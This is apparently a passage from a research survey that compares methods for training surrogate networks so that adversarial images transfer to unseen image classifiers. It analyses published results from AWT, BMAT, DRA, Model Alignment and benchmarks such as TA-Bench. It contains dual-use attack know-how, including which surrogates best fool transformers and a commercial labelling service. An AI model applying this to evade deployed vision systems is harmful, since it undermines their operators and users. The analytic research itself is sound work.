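The case for AWT thus rests on its experiments, which used 1,000 images, ten attack steps and a budget of 16/255. The most useful comparison is with PGN, an attack that looks for flat peaks by averaging gradients at 20 random points around the current image. AWT changes the image in much the same way, so the difference between their results mostly measures the effect of tuning the weights.

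| Success rate (%) | ViT-B/16 | Swin-T | DeiT-B | Inception-v3 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, MI-FGSM | 11.7 | 25.1 | 10.9 | 32.8 | 40.4 |
| ResNet-50, PGN | 49.2 | 66.0 | 49.5 | 75.3 | 80.2 |
| ResNet-50, AWT | 59.0 | 72.5 | 60.0 | 79.1 | 84.6 |
| ResNet-101, PGN | 63.0 | 73.4 | 63.5 | 81.0 | 82.1 |
| ResNet-101, AWT | 68.0 | 76.8 | 68.9 | 82.0 | 84.9 |

With a ResNet-50 surrogate, AWT beats PGN by an average of 8.8 points on nine transformers and 4.1 points on four CNNs. With a ResNet-101, the gains shrink to 4.6 and 1.4 points. Most of the improvement over MI-FGSM therefore comes from averaging gradients around the image, which does not change the weights. With an Inception-v3 surrogate, AWT beats NCS, another attack that seeks flat peaks, by an average of only 0.7 points on transformers.

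Weight tuning helps more when the attack isn't already designed to find flat peaks. Chen and colleagues added it to SIM, an attack that averages gradients over rescaled copies of the image. With a ResNet-50 surrogate, the success rate rose from 18.6% to 31.6% on ViT-B/16 and from 43.2% to 58.5% on Inception-v3.

They also propose a score for predicting transfer that also tests the flatness explanation. The score measures how much adding random noise to the surrogate's weights changes its output on an adversarial image. Images with low scores should transfer well. Across 100 adversarial images made with MI-FGSM, the score had a correlation of −0.64 with the effect on a VGG-16.

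The score is much less reliable for comparing attacks. With a ResNet-50 surrogate and moderate noise, it is 1.75 for MI-FGSM, 1.98 for PGN and 1.64 for AWT. By this measure PGN should transfer worst, but it fools ViT-B/16 four times as often as MI-FGSM. Chen and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the small number of noise samples. Another possibility is that stability under small weight changes is a poor predictor of transfer to a target with a different architecture.

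### Learning the starting point as well

Liu and colleagues' bilevel-minimax method, released in August 2026 and called BMAT, optimises three things together: the perturbation $\phi$, the surrogate's weights $\theta$, and the starting point $\delta$ from which the attack begins. At the inner level, the perturbation and the weights pull in opposite directions:

$$\max_{\phi}\; \min_{\theta}\; \Big[L(x + \phi, y; \theta) + \tau L(x, y; \theta)\Big].$$

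The weights have the same objective as in AWT, without the SAM step and with an adjustable weight $\tau$ on the clean image. At the outer level, the starting point is chosen to make the resulting perturbation $\phi^*(\delta)$ fool a reference model $P$:

$$\max_{\delta}\; L_P\big(x + \phi^*(\delta), y\big).$$

In the main ImageNet experiments, $P$ is an Inception-v3. BMAT is closer to MTA than the other methods here are, but it uses the reference model to score the starting point rather than the weights.

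Each round starts from the current $\delta$ and takes several inner steps. Each step updates the perturbation and the weights together, using one backward pass. BMAT then estimates how the result depends on $\delta$ and adjusts $\delta$ accordingly. After a few rounds, the default "fast" version runs an ordinary attack from the learned starting point without changing the weights further. A "full" version also updates the weights during this final attack.

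Liu and colleagues estimate the derivative with the implicit function theorem, which avoids unrolling the inner steps. The theorem describes how an optimum moves when its objective changes, but here $\delta$ affects only where the search begins, and a unique optimum wouldn't depend on the starting point. The estimate is better understood as a heuristic for a short, unfinished attack. They also prove that the average squared gradient of the outer objective is at most $C/\sqrt{T}$ plus error terms, where $T$ is the number of rounds. This bound doesn't guarantee transfer, and it is weak when $T$ is only two or three, as in their comparisons with longer PGD attacks.

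#### Classification results

With a ResNet-50 surrogate, BMAT raised the average success rate over ten target models from 13.4% to 18.4% for PGD and from 20.9% to 29.2% for MI-FGSM. Liu and colleagues report an average relative increase of 23.28% over 24 combinations of attacks. BMAT added only about one percentage point when the surrogate had already been fine-tuned with DRA.

The reference model isn't essential. When Liu and colleagues replaced the Inception-v3 with noisy versions of the ResNet-50 itself, average success with PGD was 18.9%. However, nearly half of the gain came from one target, MobileNet, and success on ViT rose only from 4.2% to 4.3%.

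A comparison of the fast and full versions shows what the weight updates contribute to the final attack. Both use noisy versions of the ResNet-50 as $P$ and add random resizing and momentum:

| Success rate (%) | Ordinary CNNs | Adversarially trained CNNs | Transformers | All ten targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No BMAT | 56.0 | 29.6 | 27.6 | 39.5 |
| Fast BMAT | 66.8 | 38.0 | 28.1 | 46.5 |
| Full BMAT | 68.6 | 42.0 | 30.7 | 49.3 |

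The fast version helps a lot on CNNs but hardly at all on transformers. Keeping the weight updates adds 2.5 points on transformers and 4 points on the adversarially trained networks.

#### Removing the surrogate step

Only one experiment removes the weight updates completely. It tests semantic segmentation, where a network labels every pixel of a street scene, and reports mean intersection over union (mIoU), the overlap between the predicted and true regions. A lower mIoU means a stronger attack. The surrogates, FCN and DeepLabV3-R50, and the first two targets below are CNNs. Segformer and Setr are transformers.

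| mIoU under attack (%) | UPerNet | DeepLabV3-R101 | Segformer | Setr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCN, MI-FGSM | 3.6 | 6.5 | 27.8 | 38.8 |
| FCN, learned start | 2.4 | 4.6 | 27.2 | 40.1 |
| FCN, learned start and weights | 2.7 | 5.3 | 26.6 | 38.4 |
| DeepLabV3-R50, MI-FGSM | 4.3 | 9.6 | 33.0 | 43.4 |
| DeepLabV3-R50, learned start | 1.6 | 4.0 | 29.8 | 44.4 |
| DeepLabV3-R50, learned start and weights | 2.0 | 4.5 | 28.5 | 42.6 |

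On CNNs, all of the improvement comes from the learned starting point, and adjusting the weights slightly reduces it. On transformers, adjusting the weights lowers mIoU by a further 0.6 to 1.8 points. Without the weight adjustment, the learned starting point makes the attack on Setr weaker than plain MI-FGSM. AWT's weight tuning also helped more on transformers than on CNNs, although its success rates on CNNs had less room to rise because they were already high.

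## Do these methods work for different reasons, or do they all smooth the surrogate?

Zhu and colleagues credit DRA's gains to the data distribution, while Ma and colleagues credit Model Alignment's to features that other networks share. Both gains may have a simpler explanation, which is that fine-tuning smooths the surrogate's loss around each image, so the gradient keeps pointing in a useful direction throughout the attack. If so, an attacker could replace reference models and score matching with a plain smoothness penalty.

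### Shorter gradients after alignment

Model Alignment does make the surrogate's input gradient much shorter. Ma and colleagues measured its average length on 1,000 ImageNet images, before and after aligning a ResNet-50 with a ResNet-18 and a ViT-B/16 with a ViT-T/16:

| Images | ResNet-50 before | ResNet-50 after | ViT-B/16 before | ViT-B/16 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.056 | 0.032 | 0.060 | 0.029 |
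| With Gaussian noise | 0.057 | 0.032 | 0.063 | 0.029 |
| Attacked with PGD | 0.453 | 0.171 | 0.184 | 0.055 |

They also measured the curvature of the ResNet-50's loss, using the largest eigenvalue of its Hessian with respect to the pixels. It fell from 4.16 to 1.25 on clean images. They attribute the smoothing to the reference model's soft labels, which discourage overconfidence.

These figures are weaker evidence than they look, because PGD uses only the signs of the gradient and ignores its length. Take a network with two classes, and let $m$ be the true label's logit minus the other one. If $q$ is the probability of the wrong label and $m$ is locally linear in the pixels, the loss has

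$$\text{gradient length} = q\,\lVert\nabla_x m\rVert, \qquad \text{curvature} = q(1-q)\,\lVert\nabla_x m\rVert^2.$$

Halving all the network's logits would shrink the gradient to 58% of its old length and the curvature to 26% on an image whose true label had a probability of 62%. These figures are close to the 57% and 30% measured on clean images. But it wouldn't change the gradient's direction anywhere, so PGD would produce exactly the same adversarial examples as before.

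Alignment does more than lower the surrogate's confidence, since the adversarial examples change and transfer far better. But the drop in confidence could account for much of the measured smoothing without improving the attack.

Ma and colleagues also argue that perturbations from the ordinary surrogate sit on sharp peaks of its loss, while those from the aligned surrogate sit in flatter regions. Their plots show this around a single image, which they chose because only the aligned surrogate's perturbation transferred.

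Aligning the ResNet-50 with a ViT-B/16 or a Swin made it a worse surrogate, although it was still learning from soft labels. Ma and colleagues give gradient lengths only for references that helped, so the most informative measurement, the gradient length with a transformer reference, is missing. If the gradient became shorter in that case too, smoothing can't be the main reason that alignment works.

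### Low frequencies and shared features

To look for shared features, Ma and colleagues compared perturbations from before and after alignment using the discrete cosine transform, which splits an image into patterns of increasing fineness. Averaged over 1,000 images, the difference was mostly at low frequencies, or patterns that change slowly across the image. Earlier work had linked low frequencies to features that people recognise, so Ma and colleagues conclude that the aligned surrogate's perturbations exploit more of these features. The result fits their explanation, but smoothing could also produce it by removing fine, erratic detail from the gradient.

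Alignment also made the ViT-B/16's gradient more similar to its reference model's, as it did for the ResNet-50, raising the cosine similarity from 0.026 to 0.063. Halving the logits could not cause this change in direction. However, an attacker needs the gradient to be similar to an unseen target's, and Ma and colleagues measured its similarity only to the reference model's.

Chen and colleagues offer similar evidence for Spatial Adversarial Alignment (SAA). On 100 images, they measured the cosine similarity between the surrogate's logits and the reference model's, which they call feature similarity. The table lists this similarity for clean images and the average success rate over nine targets. Adversarial examples made on an unaligned ResNet-50 succeed 42.2% of the time.

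| Reference for a ResNet-50 surrogate | Similarity before SAA | Similarity after SAA | Success after SAA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 1.000 | 0.995 | 58.8 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.057 | 0.115 | 75.8 |
| ViT-B | 0.053 | 0.141 | 63.9 |
| Swin-B | 0.035 | 0.045 | 57.5 |

SAA trains the surrogate to match the reference model's outputs, so a rise in similarity is expected, but it is a poor guide to transfer. ViT-B raises similarity the most, but DenseNet-121 produces the better surrogate. With Swin-B, similarity hardly changes, yet transfer success still improves by 15 points.

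The first row is the hardest to explain by shared features. The reference there seems to be a copy of the surrogate, and similarity falls slightly, yet success rises by 16.6 points. Adversarial training is not an obvious explanation either. Two identical networks agree on every image, altered or clean, so the global part of the adversarial loss starts at zero. At first, only the local losses give a training signal, by training each region on the network's own top label. Chen and colleagues don't report gradient lengths or curvature, so it is unclear whether this smooths the surrogate.

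### Surrogates smoothed on purpose

*Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, by Zhang and colleagues, tests smoothing directly by training surrogates to be smooth, without a reference model or an objective for transfer. It uses ResNet-18 surrogates on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50 surrogates on ImageNette. An input-gradient penalty adds the length of the loss gradient to the training loss. A Jacobian penalty does the same for the gradients of all the logits.

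They also studied mild adversarial training, which is another way to smooth a network. Suppose a training image is at a minimum of the loss, where the gradient is zero. If $\sigma$ is the largest curvature there, the worst perturbation of size $\epsilon$ raises the loss by about $\sigma\epsilon^2/2$. Training the network to resist that perturbation therefore penalises curvature.

The success rates below are averages over four CNN targets for untargeted PGD at 8/255. The gradient similarity is between the ResNet-18 surrogate and an ordinary VGG16 on CIFAR-10.

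| Surrogate training | Gradient similarity | Success, CIFAR-10 (%) | Success, ImageNette (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.141 | 81.1 | 27.1 |
| Label smoothing | 0.047 | 50.4 | 11.5 |
| Adversarial training | 0.139 | 86.9 | 58.1 |
| Input-gradient penalty | 0.139 | 95.0 | 67.9 |
| Jacobian penalty | 0.185 | 94.1 | 69.8 |
| SAM | 0.196 | 97.1 | 52.1 |
| SAM with Jacobian penalty | 0.219 | 98.4 | 77.3 |

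The results for the input-gradient penalty are the strongest evidence for the smoothing explanation. The penalty barely changes gradient similarity but raises transfer success by 14 points on CIFAR-10 and 41 on ImageNette, so smoothing alone can produce gains as large as those of many methods designed for transfer.

Smoothing the loss doesn't always help, though. Label smoothing, which moves a little probability from the true label to all the others equally, made the loss smoother on both datasets but made transfer much worse. Gradient similarity fell by two-thirds. This undermines Ma and colleagues' argument that soft labels help by smoothing the loss. A reference model's soft labels also give some wrong labels more probability than others, which may keep the surrogate's gradient useful.

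Weight-space flatness seems to work differently. SAM smoothed the loss around images less than the two input penalties did, but its surrogates' gradients were more like those of other networks, however those networks were trained. Zhang and colleagues tentatively suggest that a network trained with SAM behaves like the average of many networks. Combining SAM with the Jacobian penalty worked better than either method alone on both datasets, as one would expect if they help in different ways.

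Adversarial training can make a surrogate smoother while making its gradients less similar to the target's. As Zhang and colleagues increased the size of the training perturbations, transfer first rose and then fell. Small perturbations brought most of the gain in smoothness, while gradient similarity kept declining as the perturbations grew. Zhang and colleagues attribute this decline to training on images outside the normal data distribution. This fits their finding that CutMix, Mixup and label smoothing, which also alter the training data, reduced similarity to ordinary targets. A surrogate trained on the same distribution as the target is more likely to have a similar gradient, so the data distribution may matter even without score matching.

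Across all the surrogates, smoothness and gradient similarity together explained 69% to 92% of the variance in success, depending on the dataset, target and budget. Their relative importance also varied with the budget. For a ResNet-50 target on CIFAR-10, as the budget grew from 4/255 to 16/255, the correlation with success rose from 0.54 to 0.75 for smoothness and fell from 0.91 to 0.76 for similarity. The initial gradient direction matters most for small perturbations, but for larger ones the gradient must also stay reliable farther from the original input.

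This makes smoothing a less likely explanation for Model Alignment's gains, most of which Ma and colleagues measured at a perturbation budget of 4/255. At that budget, the input-gradient penalty improved average success by only 4 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 on ImageNette. Alignment with a ResNet-18 improved a ResNet-50's success on other CNNs by 19 to 35 points. The comparison is rough because the datasets and targets differ.

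### Do robust surrogates share features with each other?

Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, provide evidence that smoothness is not the only thing adversarial training changes. They trained 36 architectures adversarially and compared them with ordinary versions from a public library. For the transfer test, they used four small architectures as surrogates and eight larger ones as targets, with an untargeted attack at 16/255. Lower target accuracy means better transfer:

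| Surrogates | Accuracy of ordinary targets (%) | Accuracy of adversarially trained targets (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 32.9 | 48.1 |
| Adversarially trained | 26.6 | 13.2 |

Robust surrogates did better by 6 points on ordinary targets and by 35 on robust ones. A smoother gradient should help against either kind, so the much larger advantage on robust targets suggests that adversarial training also leads networks to learn similar features, which is how Awad and colleagues interpret it.

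Their attack may hide some of the benefit of smoothing because it uses integrated gradients, which add up the gradients at 20 brightness levels between a black image and the photograph. This averaging may already remove erratic detail from an ordinary surrogate's gradient, leaving less for adversarial training to improve. The two groups of networks also came from different training pipelines, so adversarial training may not be the only difference between them.

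### Is DRA a smoothness penalty in disguise?

The smoothing explanation seems to fit DRA only partly. The first term of its DCG loss is the squared length of the input gradient, which is nearly the same as the input-gradient penalty that Zhang and colleagues tested. But the second term, the trace of the Hessian, works against smoothness, because making the log probability curve downwards around a training image makes the loss curve upwards more sharply.

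The two terms can be compared directly for a ReLU network, whose logits automatic differentiation treats as locally linear in the pixels. Let $g_i$ be the input gradient of logit $i$, and $\bar g = \sum_i p_i g_i$ the average of these gradients weighted by the surrogate's probabilities. On one image, the DCG loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DCG}} = \lVert g_y - \bar g\rVert^2 - 2\sum_i p_i \lVert g_i - \bar g\rVert^2 \;\leq\; (1 - 2p_y)\,\lVert g_y - \bar g\rVert^2.$$

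The inequality, which keeps only the true label's term from the sum, implies that the Hessian term outweighs the gradient penalty whenever the true label's probability is above one half. For example, with two classes and a probability of 90%, the penalty is $0.01\,\lVert\nabla_x m\rVert^2$ and the Hessian term is $-0.18\,\lVert\nabla_x m\rVert^2$. Making the logits steeper would then lower the total.

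On images that the surrogate classifies confidently and correctly, the DCG loss therefore encourages steeper logits and lower confidence. The classification loss pushes confidence back up, so the algebra doesn't show whether a fine-tuned DRA surrogate ends up smoother. Zhu and colleagues report neither the surrogate's gradient length nor its curvature. They also have no ablation that separates the two terms, because changing $\lambda$ scales both together.

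Their results for negative $\lambda$ are nevertheless weak evidence against the smoothing explanation. A negative $\lambda$ reverses the sign of the DCG loss, so it rewards flatter logits on confidently classified images, yet transfer dropped sharply. The evidence is weak because fine-tuning can also lower the reversed loss by making the surrogate more confident.

Zhu and colleagues' comparison with other fine-tuning methods, described earlier, shows that not just any further training would have helped. AugMix raised the original ResNet-50's success on SENet-154 only from 24.8% to 34.1%, while DRA raised it to 93.9%. MEAL V2 lowered success on ResNet-152 from 61.3% to 35.3%, another case where soft labels alone did not improve transfer.

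But these alternatives are all designed to improve accuracy, so beating them provides little evidence about smoothing. A ResNet-50 with mild adversarial training would have been a much more useful comparison. Zhu and colleagues used such networks as targets, but not as surrogates.

Perturbations from different DRA surrogates were more strongly correlated than those from any other attack in the comparison, but this too could come from smoothing rather than from matching the data distribution. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, networks trained with an input-gradient penalty, a Jacobian penalty or adversarial examples also had gradients very similar to one another's. Smoothing can evidently make surrogates' gradients similar without any attempt to match the data distribution. For the input-gradient penalty, this similarity did not extend to the gradients of an ordinary target.

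DRA's targeted results remain the best evidence for the distribution explanation, though smoothing can improve targeted attacks too. On ImageNette at 16/255, the input-gradient penalty raised the average targeted success rate from 33.3% to 88.6%. But ImageNette has only ten classes, and it is much harder to make a network return one chosen label out of ImageNet's 1,000.

### Experiments that would separate the explanations

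To test DRA, a researcher could fine-tune separate copies of one ResNet-50 with the gradient penalty alone, the Hessian term alone, the full DCG loss, and mild adversarial training, adjusting the strength of each to make the copies' curvature and clean accuracy as similar as possible. The researcher would then use each copy to attack the same held-out targets, at small and large budgets and with chosen target labels.

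If the copies did equally well, smoothness would be enough to explain DRA's gains. If the full DCG loss still did better, the direction of its gradient would have to matter. One could then use a diffusion model, an image generator trained to estimate the score, to check whether that direction is closer to the score.

Model Alignment needs a different test, which keeps the reference model's labels equally soft but removes their information about which classes look alike. For each image, the researcher would leave the top class's probability unchanged and shuffle the remaining probabilities among the other classes. In the school bus example, the reference model gave "lorry" 0.25 and "tree frog" 0.05, and shuffling might swap the two. If the surrogate improved just as much with shuffled labels, the benefit would come from softness. The poor results with label smoothing suggest that most of the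 benefit would disappear with shuffled labels.

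## Do the gains carry over to target architectures the attacker never used?

A surrogate trained to fool ResNets will probably fool other ResNets, but attackers rarely know the target's architecture. They can rely on the gain only if it also appears on networks unlike any used to make the surrogate. Most of the original papers only partly test this. Two later benchmarks tested several of the methods on the same wide range of targets and found differences that mostly did not appear in the original experiments.

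### What a fair test needs

The targets should come from architecture families that none of the reference models belong to. A family is a group of networks with the same basic design, such as the ResNets or the Inception networks. If a method has no reference models, the targets should at least come from a different family than the surrogate. The targets must also not be used for tuning.

The comparison should also use as strong an attack with the ordinary surrogate as with the trained one. The test should include the resizing and cropping that a deployed classifier applies to each image, because the attacker can't see or copy that step. When Li and colleagues ran a basic attack from a ResNet-50, the targets' average accuracy was 86.2% without their usual preprocessing and 87.8% with it, so leaving it out slightly overstates the attack's success.

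### How the original experiments measure up

On CIFAR-10, the gains from Meta-Transfer Attack (MTA) carry over reasonably well to new architectures. Its reference models were ResNets, SeResNets and MobileNets, while four of its five undefended targets were ShuffleNets and SqueezeNets. On those four, Qin and colleagues improved on PGD by an average of 37.8 percentage points. The gain was 40.0 points on MobileNet-V3, whose family was among the references, so the improvement barely depended on whether the references included a relative of the target. However, all five targets are compact CNNs, so these results don't cover larger or non-convolutional models.

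On ImageNet, every MTA target is a ResNet, an Inception network or a hybrid of the two, and so are most of the reference models. A few results cross from one family to the other. With Inception-V3 as the reference, MTA fooled Inception-V4 90.9% of the time and ResNet-152 only 74.1%. The success rates of attacks run directly on Inception-V3 fell by about as much between the two targets, so MTA's lead over momentum with random resizing and padding shrank only from 29 points to 26. However, the surrogate was a small ResNet, so the attacker had already used an architecture from ResNet-152's family.

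The group of references with two ResNets and a DenseNet is a cleaner case because it includes no Inception network. With this group, MTA beat the best baseline by 3.5 points on Inception-V3, 10.0 on Inception-V4 and 4.9 on the hybrid, Inception-ResNet-V2. These gains across CNN families are real but modest, and they provide no evidence about transformers.

The Dark Surrogate Model (DSM) also used different architecture families for its references and its undefended targets. The references came from the ResNet, DenseNet and MobileNet families, while the three undefended targets are all Inception-type networks.

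Zhu and colleagues tested DRA, which uses no reference models, on a wide range of CNNs but only one transformer, ViT-B/16. Ma and colleagues tested Model Alignment on four transformers and found that aligning a ResNet-50 with another CNN improved transfer to most of them very little at a small perturbation budget.

### The 2026 benchmark

Wang and colleagues tested six of the methods under the same protocol. They took 1,000 images from a standard ImageNet-compatible set, resized them to 224 × 224 pixels, and ran untargeted attacks with ten steps of 1.6/255 and a perturbation budget of 16/255. They used MI-FGSM as the attack unless a method came with its own optimiser.

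The undefended targets were four CNNs (ResNet-50, VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3) and four transformers (ViT, Swin, PiT and Visformer). PiT adds the pooling layers familiar from CNNs, and Visformer mixes attention with convolution. The benchmark also has five defended targets.

The second-to-last column below is the average over VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3, and the last column is the average over the four transformers. These averages leave out ResNet-50 because most of the methods start from it.

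| Success rate (%) | VGG-16 | ViT | Swin | Three CNNs | Four transformers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50, MI-FGSM | 57.9 | 14.5 | 28.1 | 49.6 | 22.8 |
| MTA | 89.8 | 20.4 | 33.6 | 80.4 | 28.9 |
| AGS | 86.5 | 28.2 | 35.7 | 84.8 | 33.5 |
| DSM | 96.5 | 28.4 | 55.8 | 88.1 | 45.4 |
| Model Alignment | 95.8 | 38.4 | 70.9 | 90.6 | 59.2 |
| Adversarial Weight Tuning (AWT) | 91.5 | 60.0 | 81.3 | 89.5 | 74.5 |
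| DRA | 96.8 | 75.3 | 86.4 | 96.5 | 82.0 |

Testing only on VGG-16 would make DSM, Model Alignment and DRA look equally good, because their success rates on it differ by at most one percentage point. On ViT, DRA succeeds nearly twice as often as Model Alignment and more than two and a half times as often as DSM.

MTA shows the widest gap between CNN and transformer targets. It gains 32 points over MI-FGSM on VGG-16 but only 6 on ViT and less than 2 on PiT. Its training rewards whatever fools a set of CNNs, and much of what it learns seems to be specific to CNNs. This would be the same overfitting that appeared with Inception-ResNet-V2, on a larger scale. Qin and colleagues never used a transformer as a reference model, so nobody knows whether one would fix the problem or just move it to other architectures.

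The gains from DRA and AWT carry over to ViT almost in full, while MTA, Model Alignment and DSM lose most of theirs. The ratio of successes to failures is a fairer measure here than percentage points, because a method that already succeeds 90% of the time has little room to improve. MTA multiplies that ratio by 6.4 on VGG-16 and by 1.5 on ViT. The corresponding factors are 17 and 3.7 for Model Alignment, 20 and 2.3 for DSM, 22 and 18 for DRA, and 7.8 and 8.8 for AWT.

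Doing without a reference model is evidently not enough to make the gains carry over. MTA, DSM and Model Alignment, whose gains carry over less well, all learn from other networks, while DRA and AWT don't. But AGS has no reference model either, and its ratio rises only 2.3-fold on ViT.

DRA's result is especially convincing because PiT, Visformer and Swin were not targets in its original paper. Even if Zhu and colleagues chose $\lambda$ by looking at their own targets, they could not have tuned it to these three. DRA fools the three models 77.7%, 88.7% and 86.4% of the time, compared with 22.5%, 26.2% and 28.1% for MI-FGSM on the ordinary ResNet-50.

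DRA fooled a ViT-B/16 58.5% of the time in the original experiments, and it is unclear why the benchmark figure for ViT is 17 points higher. The baselines hardly changed; SGM, for example, went from 18.8% to 18.9%. Momentum doesn't explain the rise, because it slightly reduced transfer from the original DRA surrogate. The two ViT targets may have had different weights, or the surrogates may have differed, but in either case the original paper did not exaggerate this gain.

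### Reading the rows with care

The benchmark's rows don't all start from the same network. MTA, DSM and AGS use their own trained surrogates, and adversarial examples made on these fool ResNet-50 only 69% to 83% of the time. The DRA, Model Alignment and AWT surrogates keep ResNet-50's architecture, and their examples fool it at least 94% of the time. The proper baseline for MTA would be an ordinarily trained network with the same small architecture as its surrogate, but the benchmark doesn't include one.

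Comparisons within a row are safer because only the target changes, so the difference between MTA's results on VGG-16 and ViT is more informative than MTA's place in the ranking.

The published overall average also distorts the comparison because its thirteen targets include ResNet-50, which MI-FGSM attacks directly and fools 99.9% of the time. MTA leads MI-FGSM by 8.7 points in that average and by 12.1 points without ResNet-50.

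The benchmark also doesn't control for the amount of training. Model Alignment fine-tunes for one epoch by design and DRA for twenty, while AWT needs no training before the attack. Running Model Alignment for longer, or with a different reference model, might narrow its gap to DRA.

The success rates include errors the targets would have made without an attack, but for the undefended transformers these can account for no more than a few points. I-FGSM, the weakest attack from ResNet-50, scores only 7.5% on ViT.

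### LGV and the "more Bayesian" surrogate

The benchmark lists these two methods separately, among attacks that combine several models. According to the table's caption, Wang and colleagues crafted the examples on ResNet-50, VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3 together. If so, all four CNNs were surrogates and only the transformers were held out.

| Success rate (%) | Inception-v3 | ViT | Swin | Four transformers |
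|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four ordinary CNNs together | 99.5 | 32.2 | 65.3 | 54.4 |
| LGV | 80.6 | 28.0 | 55.9 | 44.6 |
| "More Bayesian" surrogate | 96.5 | 53.7 | 82.1 | 71.0 |

The LGV row fits the caption poorly. An attack that uses Inception-v3's gradient should fool that model almost every time, as the plain combination of four CNNs does. LGV's 80.6% rate looks more like transfer from a ResNet-50 alone, which is how Gubri and colleagues originally ran the method.

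How well LGV did depends on which surrogates it used. It doubled MI-FGSM's success on transformers if it used only a ResNet-50, but did ten points worse than attacking the four ordinary networks together if it used all four architectures. The "more Bayesian" surrogate improves on the ordinary networks in either case. Its 53.7% success on ViT is far above the 21.7% in its original paper, though at twice the perturbation budget.

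### How much would a better attack have achieved?

MI-FGSM is a weak baseline by 2026 standards. Wang and colleagues tested dozens of attacks that leave the ResNet-50 unchanged, and some of them transfer to transformers about as well as attacks that use the best surrogates trained for transfer.

AWT should again be compared with PGN, which does not tune the weights. PGN fools ViT 50.1% of the time and AWT 60.0%. This 9.9-point difference is almost the same as the 9.8 points Chen and colleagues measured on ViT-B/16. Over the four transformers, PGN averages 67.3% and AWT 74.5%. Tuning the weights therefore accounts for about seven of the 52 points by which AWT beats MI-FGSM on transformers.

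MEF, an attack that samples the image's neighbourhood to search for flat peaks, comes closer to DRA. From an ordinary ResNet-50, MEF averages 81.6% on the four transformers, compared with 82.0% for DRA. DRA is better on ViT (75.3% to 68.4%), and MEF is slightly better on PiT and Swin. OPS beats both, with an average of 94.8%.

Wang and colleagues advise against comparing attacks of different types like this, because an attacker could combine them. For example, an attacker could run MEF or OPS on a DRA surrogate, but the benchmark doesn't test such combinations. It therefore shows that adversarial examples made on a fine-tuned ResNet-50 can transfer to transformers the attacker never used, but not that fine-tuning improves an already strong attack.

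### What happens with a stronger attack

TA-Bench, the 2023 benchmark by Li and colleagues, does test combinations, using a perturbation budget of 8/255 and 100 steps of size 1/255. DRA's poor result with a stronger attack comes from this benchmark, which also covers three other trained surrogates. Every target classified all 5,000 test images correctly before the attack, so no success can be due to a mistake on the unmodified image.

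The ResNet-50 surrogate has nine targets: two older CNNs (VGG-19 and Inception-v3), two newer CNNs (EfficientNetV2-M and ConvNeXt-B), four transformers (ViT-B, DeiT-B, BEiT-B and Swin-B), and MLP-Mixer, which uses neither convolution nor attention.

The basic attack is I-FGSM, and the combined attack adds momentum and random image changes. The table gives the average success rate over the nine targets, calculated as 100% minus the accuracy Li and colleagues report.

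| ResNet-50 surrogate | Basic attack (%) | Combined attack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 12.2 | 64.3 |
| Adversarially trained | 52.5 | 57.0 |
| DRA | 51.4 | 48.9 |
| "More Bayesian" | 36.6 | 72.9 |
| LGV | 25.2 | 68.2 |

With the basic attack, every form of training helps, even at this smaller budget. With the combined attack, the adversarially trained network and DRA both do worse than the ordinary ResNet-50. Only the "more Bayesian" surrogate and LGV still improve on it, by 8.6 and 3.9 points respectively.

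The two that keep a gain use many slightly different sets of weights during the attack, while the two that lose it are single networks. Altering the image at every step may already provide most of the benefit of a smoother single network, but not the added benefit of varied weights. This interpretation rests on only four results, but it agrees with Gubri and colleagues' finding that variation among the LGV weights matters as well as flatness.

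The adversarially trained row also allows a comparison missing from the DRA paper. With the basic attack, an adversarially trained ResNet-50 does about as well as DRA (52.5% versus 51.4%). When Li and colleagues instead limited the total (Euclidean) size of the perturbation, DRA did slightly better (35.7% versus 32.8%). Since the two are this close on unfamiliar architectures, much of DRA's untargeted gain could come from something adversarial training also provides, such as smoothness, and relatively little from matching the data distribution.

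One reason for caution about the ranking is that the same four researchers wrote both TA-Bench and the paper on its top-ranked method, the "more Bayesian" surrogate. Another is that they tuned each method's settings against the same targets used for the ranking, though on 500 separate images. To check whether this tuning decided the outcome, they ran the attacks on 15 other models and reached the same conclusion about the trained surrogates.

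### "CNN" and "transformer" are broad labels

Averages over CNNs can hide large differences between old and new designs. Li and colleagues also ran the combined attack from an ordinary ResNet-152. It fooled two older CNNs, VGG-19 and Inception-v3, about 90% of the time, but the newer EfficientNetV2-M only 67.6% of the time and ConvNeXt-B 70.8%. Success rates on transformers ranged from 49.8% for Swin-B to 64.9% for BEiT-B, so the rates for the newer CNNs were closer to BEiT-B's than to VGG-19's.

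The three held-out CNNs in the 2026 benchmark are all older designs, so the high scores on them, from 80% for MTA to 97% for DRA, probably overstate how well these surrogates would do against a recent CNN. MTA in particular might do poorly on ConvNeXt, because ConvNeXt borrows several design choices from transformers.

The choice of surrogate architecture matters at least as much as the choice of target. In both benchmarks, the fine-tuned CNN surrogates were ResNet-50s. Li and colleagues chose that network because the published code for the methods uses it. When they took an ordinary ConvNeXt-B and changed only how the gradient passes backwards through its activation functions, the combined attack succeeded 81.2% of the time, compared with 72.9% for the best fine-tuned ResNet-50.

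The two averages share eight of their nine targets and differ in one because each surrogate is left out of its own average. An attacker who starts from a ResNet-50 might therefore gain more by downloading a newer network than by fine-tuning the old one. It is an open question whether fine-tuning would also improve a ConvNeXt.

### Large pretrained targets

Every target in the two benchmarks' main comparisons assigns ImageNet labels, and the surrogates learned from the same photographs. Neither comparison includes a target such as CLIP, which learns to match images with captions from the web and so differs from a ResNet-50 in training data and task as well as architecture. The closest test among the original experiments is Zhu and colleagues' attack on Google's image-labelling service, whose architecture and training data they did not know. DRA improved on the baselines there.

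If the target were CLIP, DRA's assumption that the surrogate and target have learned the same data distribution would be only partly true, because the surrogate was trained on ImageNet and CLIP on a much wider range of captioned images. MTA and Model Alignment could in principle use a CLIP-type model as a reference, but CLIP-type models would then no longer be a held-out family. A useful first experiment would test the DRA and "more Bayesian" surrogates against several CLIP-type models, using both a basic and a combined attack with a perturbation budget of 8/255 or less.

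## Do the gains carry over to targets trained or defended differently?

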